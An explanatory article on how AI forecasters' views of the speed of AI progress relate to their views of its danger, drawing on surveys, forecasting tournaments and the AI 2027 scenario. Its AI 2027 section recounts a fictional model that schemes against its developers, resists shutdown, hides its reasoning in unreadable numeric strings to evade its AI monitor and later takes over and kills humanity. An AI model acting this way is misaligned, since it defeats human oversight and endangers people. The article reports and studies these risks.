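# Why AI optimists and AI pessimists disagree about how fast AI will change the world

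## What the speed and the outcome of AI progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people need thought to do, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a program. Public argument about AI grew after the company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Much of it is about how fast AI will change the world and whether the change will be for the better. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, but in practice certain answers tend to go together, in combinations a newcomer wouldn't expect.

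People who predict rapid AI progress can also fear its outcome, and the best-known warning of 2025 was a forecast of extreme speed. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes the coming years period by period. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that in the scenario AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, by early 2028. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI then destroys humanity. Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the best-known reassurance, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, expected its large effects to take decades, and argued that people can stay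 in control of it without drastic measures.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, reduces the dispute between the two papers to two questions: how long AI will take to have widespread consequences, and whether those consequences will include a superintelligent AI with a disastrous agenda of its own. The *AI 2027* team mostly agrees. The team wrote in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that the public had come to see the two groups as the "fast" people and the "slow" people, which was "not quite that simple" but close.

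AI has already progressed rapidly in at least one sense. As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### Four meanings of "fast"

A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, such as finishing a day's software work, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the test for American lawyers. The first time a program did that was a milestone in capability, even if no law firm changed how it worked. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive.

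"Fast" can also describe takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. Chess is a small example. Only a few years separated the first programs that could beat professional players from programs that could beat everyone, as Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

Another kind of speed is how quickly a product reaches its users. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its release. A company can add a new model to an existing app overnight, so this kind of speed depends mostly on the developer and on public curiosity.

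Diffusion takes longer. It is the spread of a technology into work and life, including the changes in habits, firms and laws that it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from the economic historian Paul David's study of electric power. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they also had to change how they organized, hired and trained workers.

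In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of people with access to an AI capability is a poor measure of its diffusion, though people often use it as one. It shows little about how many people use the capability, for how long, and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

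### AGI, superintelligence and the loop between them

A timeline also depends on which milestone it predicts. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently. Alexander counts AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of that by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, sets the threshold at AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus has a less demanding question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which is based on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a weak milestone reveals little about AI's effects.

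These differences can make people seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version in mind. They will then seem to expect a long takeoff because they measure it from an earlier starting point.

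Superintelligence also has weaker and stronger definitions. Alexander's weaker test requires AI to be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may lead in each field. His stronger test, named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires an AI that could make a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually frame it, so they see little meaning in a predicted date for superintelligence.

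The main reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Farrell quotes an early version of this argument from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research was already "a larval version" of recursive self-improvement, though no system was yet rewriting its own code unaided.

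Specialists use "slow takeoff" for something most people would call very fast. Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then creates, within months, weeks or days, technologies that humans would have needed centuries to reach. On what specialists call a slow view, robots and factories must first become part of the feedback loop, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within a matter of years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither kind of takeoff, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

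Some writers also use "slow" to mean smooth, without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff could well finish earlier than an abrupt one.

### Fast on one question, slow on another

The "slow" camp looks less slow once the speed of progress in AI capabilities is separated from the speed of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, because firms, professions and laws set the pace. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they called the reaction strange, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. That answer is consistent, but it means that news about capabilities, which is most of the news about AI, can do little to settle the argument with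 them.

Alexander, on the other side, expects society to change more slowly than his association with *AI 2027* suggests. He defines a "diffusion gap" between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them, and his median estimate for that gap is 10 years. His median for the step from AGI to AI beyond the top human geniuses is only 4 years. Added to his 2034 median for AGI, these figures put superhuman AI at about 2038 and AI doing half of knowledge work at about 2044. Medians do not strictly add up this way, and the single scenario he considers most likely is faster, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. The order matters more than the dates, because if machines pass the best humans before workplaces have adopted human-level ones, slow diffusion protects society less than it seems to.

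Cotra argues that the disagreement is now about takeoff, or how quickly AGI would remake the physical world. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Today, she writes, even relative sceptics about existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) often expect something they call AGI within five or ten years, but doubt that it will quickly remake the physical world. She thinks the answer to the takeoff question would change a person's view of the larger matter.

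### Size and direction

How much AI changes the world, how soon it does so, and whether the change is good are separate questions. Electricity spread slowly but had an enormous effect, so Narayanan and Kapoor can call AI "normal" and still expect it to be transformative. They reject the label of sceptic and say their view could seem sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

The bigger the change AI brings, the more good or harm it can do. Altman writes that because hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, a small new ability can do a great deal of good, and a small flaw in its behavior can do a great deal of harm. Avoiding such flaws is called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Rothman, in *Two Paths for A.I.*, an essay on the same two papers, describes it as the set of techniques for making AI act according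 to human commands and values. Altman sets a more demanding standard, that AI should act on what people collectively want over the long term. By that standard, a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes is misaligned, even if it does exactly what its owner intended.

The word "optimist" can describe someone who expects a great deal of AI or someone who fears little from it, and these are often different people. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argued that most of the supposed optimists in the dispute with "doomers" were sceptics about superintelligence. He called them normalizers. They are calm because they expect less of the technology. Some worry about biased algorithms and others are excited about start-ups, but they hold the same sorts of opinions about AI as about social media or cryptocurrency.

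Altman's view about the size of AI's effects is therefore closer to that of the people who fear extinction than to that of the normalizers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticize this common ground. In an interview with the broadcaster KQED, they described AI's boosters and doomers as two sides of one coin, since both assume the technology has a power that Bender and Hanna think it lacks. They aren't optimists either. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that companies oversell AI and that it still does serious damage, for instance when police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition match.

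### Four views

Crossing speed with outcome gives four positions. Speed here means how soon AI changes the world at large.

| | Mostly dangerous or harmful | Mostly beneficial or manageable |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | *Fast-and-dangerous view:* AI will soon far exceed humans, and this is likely to go badly unless much changes. Kokotajlo and colleagues | *Fast-and-beneficial view:* AI will soon be transformative, and this will mostly be good. Altman |
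| **Slowly, or less than claimed** | *Slow-and-harmful view:* AI is less capable or less productive than claimed, and it does serious harm anyway. Bender and Hanna | *Slow-and-manageable view:* AI's effects will spread over decades, and ordinary institutions can deal with its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor |

The cells are only approximate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, has since pushed back his dates, the Irish Examiner reported, but he still belongs in the same cell. Altman's confidence is conditional, since the first step on his own list is to solve the alignment problem. The outcome columns also present as definite predictions what many people think of as probabilities. Alexander, who helped write the bleak *AI 2027* scenario, estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would want to.

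Wink (2026) drew a similar square on a personal blog, but with axes for whether AI is like past breakthroughs and whether it will benefit many people or few. *The AI Con* falls in the corner for "like the past, benefits few", and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* falls in the corner for "unlike the past, benefits few". Wink's first axis is about the kind of technology AI is and doesn't mention dates, yet the corners look much the same as when the axis is speed. Many people seem to use "fast" as shorthand for "unlike anything before".

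People tend to expect AI progress to be either fast and dangerous or slow and manageable, so knowing their view on speed helps predict their view on outcome. This pattern needs explaining, but the other two combinations also have prominent proponents, including Altman, Bender and Hanna. Only surveys can measure how uneven the split is.

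## How often expecting fast progress goes with expecting danger

The most direct test of the pattern is to ask the same people when they expect AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and see whether those who expect AGI soonest also give the highest risks. Researchers have rarely published that comparison. Heninger (2022), writing for the research group AI Impacts, mentioned an informal graph in which answers to two questions about "doom" seemed correlated, but put little trust in it and wished for a proper survey of AI safety researchers.

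Most of the evidence compares groups, such as AI experts and the general public. Group averages can mislead, because one group can expect faster progress and be more worried than another even if, within each group, those who expect faster progress are no more worried than the rest.

### AI safety leaders

A February 2026 survey comes closest to testing this link directly. The organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research asked attendees beforehand for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers also asked when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not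 employers adopted it. The median answer was 2033.

People who gave earlier dates had a slight tendency to give higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means that risk estimates fall along a straight line as dates get later. Differences in timelines therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation). With only 59 people, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

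The choice of invitees probably weakened the correlation. Everyone in the sample gave at least even odds of AGI by 2045 and put the risk at 5% or higher, so the survey mostly compares people who were already worried. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics also objected that the organizers had chosen people partly for their shared views.

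The deadline in the question has the opposite effect. If AGI arrives in 2045, it has 55 years to cause a disaster before 2100, and if it arrives in 2030, it has 70. Some correlation would therefore appear even if everyone thought AGI equally dangerous in any given year.

Respondents' timelines made a clearer difference to their priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward putting in fewer.

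### AI researchers

The largest survey includes many researchers who don't work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They responded in October 2023, so their answers don't reflect the three years of rapid progress since then.

Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Respondents then had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one (for example, human extinction).

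Grace and colleagues don't report whether the researchers who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks, but they have made the anonymized answers public, so anyone could check.

Changes between the survey's waves offer indirect evidence against a link between expecting fast progress and expecting danger. From 2022 to 2023, the year by which researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date moved by only one year, yet the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The waves drew on different people, and the 2023 wave added new conferences, but respondents from the original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

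Where respondents studied gives another indirect comparison. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines about 11 years earlier than the rest, but whether they look more pessimistic or more optimistic depends on the question. When asked about extinction, they gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. When asked about the five outcomes, they gave an extremely bad one the same 5% as everyone else but gave an extremely good one a higher probability.

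AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 38% chose faster progress, 35% chose slower progress and 27% chose the current speed, so AI researchers as a group don't treat speed as a danger in itself.

The researchers also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

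Some researchers distrust the survey altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many questions came from a "doomer" perspective. He objected in particular that some questions told respondents to assume human-level machines would be built. That assumption also makes the outcome question a poor test of whether people who expect fast progress also expect danger. A researcher who expects such machines in ten years and one who expects them in two hundred must both answer as if they will arrive, so the risk estimate leaves out the second researcher's doubts.

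Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the sample leaned toward junior people with time to answer emails. Grace and colleagues found that she was partly right, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average author. But 59% of those who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% in the whole sample, so the imbalance can't have changed the result much.

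### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events, and 89 experts, mostly specialists in particular risks. They spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

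The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, as well as more danger. They gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the superforecasters gave it 1%.

Timelines explain only part of the gap in risk, though. When the superforecasters had to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, still only half of what the experts gave without that assumption. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the superforecasters' probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Their low estimates of extinction risk must therefore come mostly from something other than doubt that AGI will arrive this century.

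Another comparison suggests the same, less reliably. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* feeds each group's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into a model of when AI will become transformative. The model gives a median date of 2052 and a 74% probability by 2100 with the experts' figures, and 2065 and 66% with the superforecasters'. These differences are modest compared with the eightfold gap in risk. But the dates come from the model, and the superforecasters themselves expected much slower progress. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined for them as AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

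Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most concerned about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If their concern came mainly from expecting rapid progress, their near-term forecasts should have been extreme too.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The clearest miss in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, the superforecasters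 had given what actually happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The more worried group predicted the speed of AI more accurately, but that doesn't make it right about the danger. Across individual participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

The accuracy scores cover much more than AI, which limits what the result can show. Both groups expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts may have expected technology in general to move fast, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

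### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of which beliefs go together in the same person. The 111 respondents had training or experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the ratings formed two clusters.

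People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others generally overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the second cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to agree that it would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

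This survey asked when people *should* build AGI rather than when they would. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to see AI as a tool, which makes sense because people who think a machine is safe have less reason to wait for it. But this doesn't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more afraid.

Two of the nine statements come closer. The first was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics gave it an average of 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. But the statement combines a date with a judgment about worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 and wants to prepare now would reject it, as would someone who expects AGI next year. The second, that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, is only about capability. Safety researchers gave it an average of 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. That fits the pattern, although the safety group had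 only about ten people.

Field also found that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the concept well thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

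Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the concern may come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Respondents in the same survey also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their views barely changed. This result doesn't support the ignorance explanation, though it is a weak test of it. Both sides also had gaps in their knowledge, as the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts.

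The clusters overlap more than you would expect from their labels. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, so the exact shares matter less than how the answers cluster.

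### The public expects less and likes it less

The pattern reverses when experts are compared with the general public. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. They also judged whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

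| Group | Median year for eight-hour software tasks | Share expecting a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The group with the earliest date is the most positive, and the group with the latest date is the least positive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts and were less worried. In 2026 they gave an earlier date than the experts for these software tasks but were still more positive.

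The public's doubts seem to concern ordinary life. In the survey, 39% of the public expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions, and about two-thirds expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts were as pessimistic about relationships, but 58.3% of them thought AI would improve decisions. These harms don't require AGI, let alone superintelligence, so a person can expect both slow progress and harm.

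Someone could also answer that AI's effect on the US will probably be positive while giving extinction a 10% chance, so a positive answer doesn't imply that they see a low risk of catastrophe. The panel asked about catastrophe separately in its ninth wave, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers. Because the table compares groups, it can't show whether the members of the public who expect the fastest progress are more hopeful or more afraid than the rest of the public.

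Expectations of AI's impact have risen since the panel began in the summer of 2025. Panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale from the writer Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with both groups widened. The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so the rise doesn't show whether panelists became more hopeful or more worried.

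### How much depends on the wording

Small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and got 2047. They asked others about every occupation, and got 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year also put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put them 34 years away.

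Risk estimates depend just as much on how the question is worded. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. It was 10% when the question was about human inability to control AI, although that is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. In an earlier experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

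Reporting can also introduce errors. In the expert panel's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. It then presented the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that a small party will win 23% of the vote isn't giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. The institute had corrected the wording by December 2025.

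The critics also thought the "slow" scenario was too fast. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the panel's researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair defense of the question, but it means the people who chose "slow" had very different expectations.

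Because of these effects, comparing groups that answered the same question, as in the tournament and the expert panel, is more reliable than comparing results from different surveys. For example, the safety leaders' estimate of 2033 and the AI researchers' estimate of 2047 were based on different definitions of human-level AI and made more than two years apart.

### Where the pattern appears and where it reverses

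Expectations of fast progress and fear of AI occur together outside the AI safety community. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half thought the risk of losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe was already at or above the level they found acceptable. IST didn't say whether the same people held both views. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* notes that the survey closed before several incidents in 2026 in which companies lost control of AI models.

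The link between expecting fast progress and expecting danger is clearest when comparing AI safety leaders with AI researchers at large, and the experts of 2022 with that year's superforecasters. In each pair, the group that gave earlier dates was also more worried. The link is weak among the safety leaders themselves, and the published results of the main survey of AI researchers don't test it. It reverses between the public and specialists, since the public expects slower progress but a worse outcome, and in 2026 it also reversed between superforecasters and experts. Beliefs about speed help predict fears mainly among specialists, and even there they leave most of the disagreement about danger unexplained.

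## The case that AI progress will be fast and dangerous

Specialists who expect both rapid progress and catastrophe usually have an argument that connects the two. In its strongest form, it has six steps.

1. AI systems take over AI research, first the programming and later the choice of experiments.
2. Research speeds up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next one sooner.
3. AI overtakes the best humans in every field that matters for power, such as science, hacking, persuasion and military planning.
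4. Training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended.
5. Companies and countries race one another, so nobody stops for long enough to find and fix the fault.
6. Humans lose control of the AI systems, and with it control of their own future.

Automated research, faster progress and superhuman ability are reasons to expect rapid change, but someone could accept all of them and still be as hopeful as Altman. The argument for danger rests on the claim about goals. That claim doesn't depend on when AI becomes very capable, only on whether it does, because people can retrain or switch off a weak system with bad goals. Racing links speed to danger. If takeoff lasts months, developers have only months to discover that a system's goals are wrong, and a close rival could overtake them if they delay. If they had decades and no rival, the same fault might be an ordinary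 engineering problem.

A person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be only 26%. That happens to be close to the median risk estimate of the safety leaders in the February 2026 survey.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues turned this argument into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Throughout the story, they track what they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain does as much research in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, meaning ways to get more out of the same computing power. These account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding computing power, which grows at its normal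 rate in the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about 5 times as fast.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 writes code well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does any coding job better, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder | 4 |
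| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. This pace was roughly their median guess given how the scenario's 2027 begins, but they thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. What takes a year in the scenario could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

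The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. The company writes down the rules and principles it wants them to follow, but its researchers can't look inside a model to check whether the training worked, so they can only watch its behavior. Outside the narrow range of tasks where answers can be checked, training rewards answers that seem honest as much as answers that are. Agent-2 comes out mostly aligned. Agent-3 produces whatever looks good to its developers. Agent-4 develops its own drives, such as continuing AI research and avoiding shutdown, and schemes against the company. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4 but can't keep up, partly because Agent-4 reasons in strings of numbers that neither humans nor Agent-3 can read.

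Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice bad goals in them much more easily, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

The story splits when OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company and the government keep using it because they fear falling behind China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and people hand more and more decisions to AI. The Irish Examiner recounts that by mid-2030 the AI has killed all humans to make room for solar panels and data centers. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4 off, brings in outside experts and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and prospers, but a small committee controls the superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo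 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### Why slow institutions don't save anyone in the story

Laws, budgets and habits slow most new technologies, and Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accept that this applies to AI. In their scenario, early AI agents are slow to gain widespread use, and bureaucracy delays the US military's purchases in late 2026. But the takeoff happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which keeps its Agent-2 and Agent-3 models to itself and uses them for research. AI can therefore go from the best coder to the best AI researcher in about six months, even if hospitals, banks and factories don't change how they work.

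In the AI 2027 scenario, fear of China keeps the US government from restraining OpenBrain, the leading American AI company. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, and by August the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. The White House knows that AI is unpopular but thinks losing to China would be worse. It lets OpenBrain carry on when trailing companies ask for regulation, and it draws up plans to seize those companies' data centers for OpenBrain if America's lead shrinks.

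In this scenario, factories and building permits are the last obstacles to rapid change. In 2028, when superintelligence already exists, the United States and China both open special economic zones where AI systems can direct the building of robots without the usual red tape. Each government waives its rules because it expects the other to do the same.

The point about research inside one company is the most convincing of these answers, because it doesn't require any institution to move quickly. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion doesn't apply to it, since they are describing how everyone else adopts AI. The economic zones are more doubtful, because two governments would have to give up ordinary controls within months. The scenario's prediction that China would start to merge its AI companies into a single national effort in mid-2026 is already late, as companies such as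 DeepSeek and Alibaba still run separate projects.

### How the forecasts have moved

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Eli Lifland, a co-author and champion forecaster, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine.

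The team first moved its forecasts later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as its new horizon for superintelligence. Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

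The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

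The team's methods give dates more than a year apart. Its full model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher when restricted to runs that match the latest evidence of acceleration. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending AI company staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The team also published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors. Its forecasts moved by years within ten months and could easily move again.

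Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At the original 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI had sped up research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly came from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Leading AI companies' revenue was at 80% of its predicted level at the time, and has since exceeded the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate probably changed so much partly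 because the speed-up is hard to measure.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

Most of the November change came from one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

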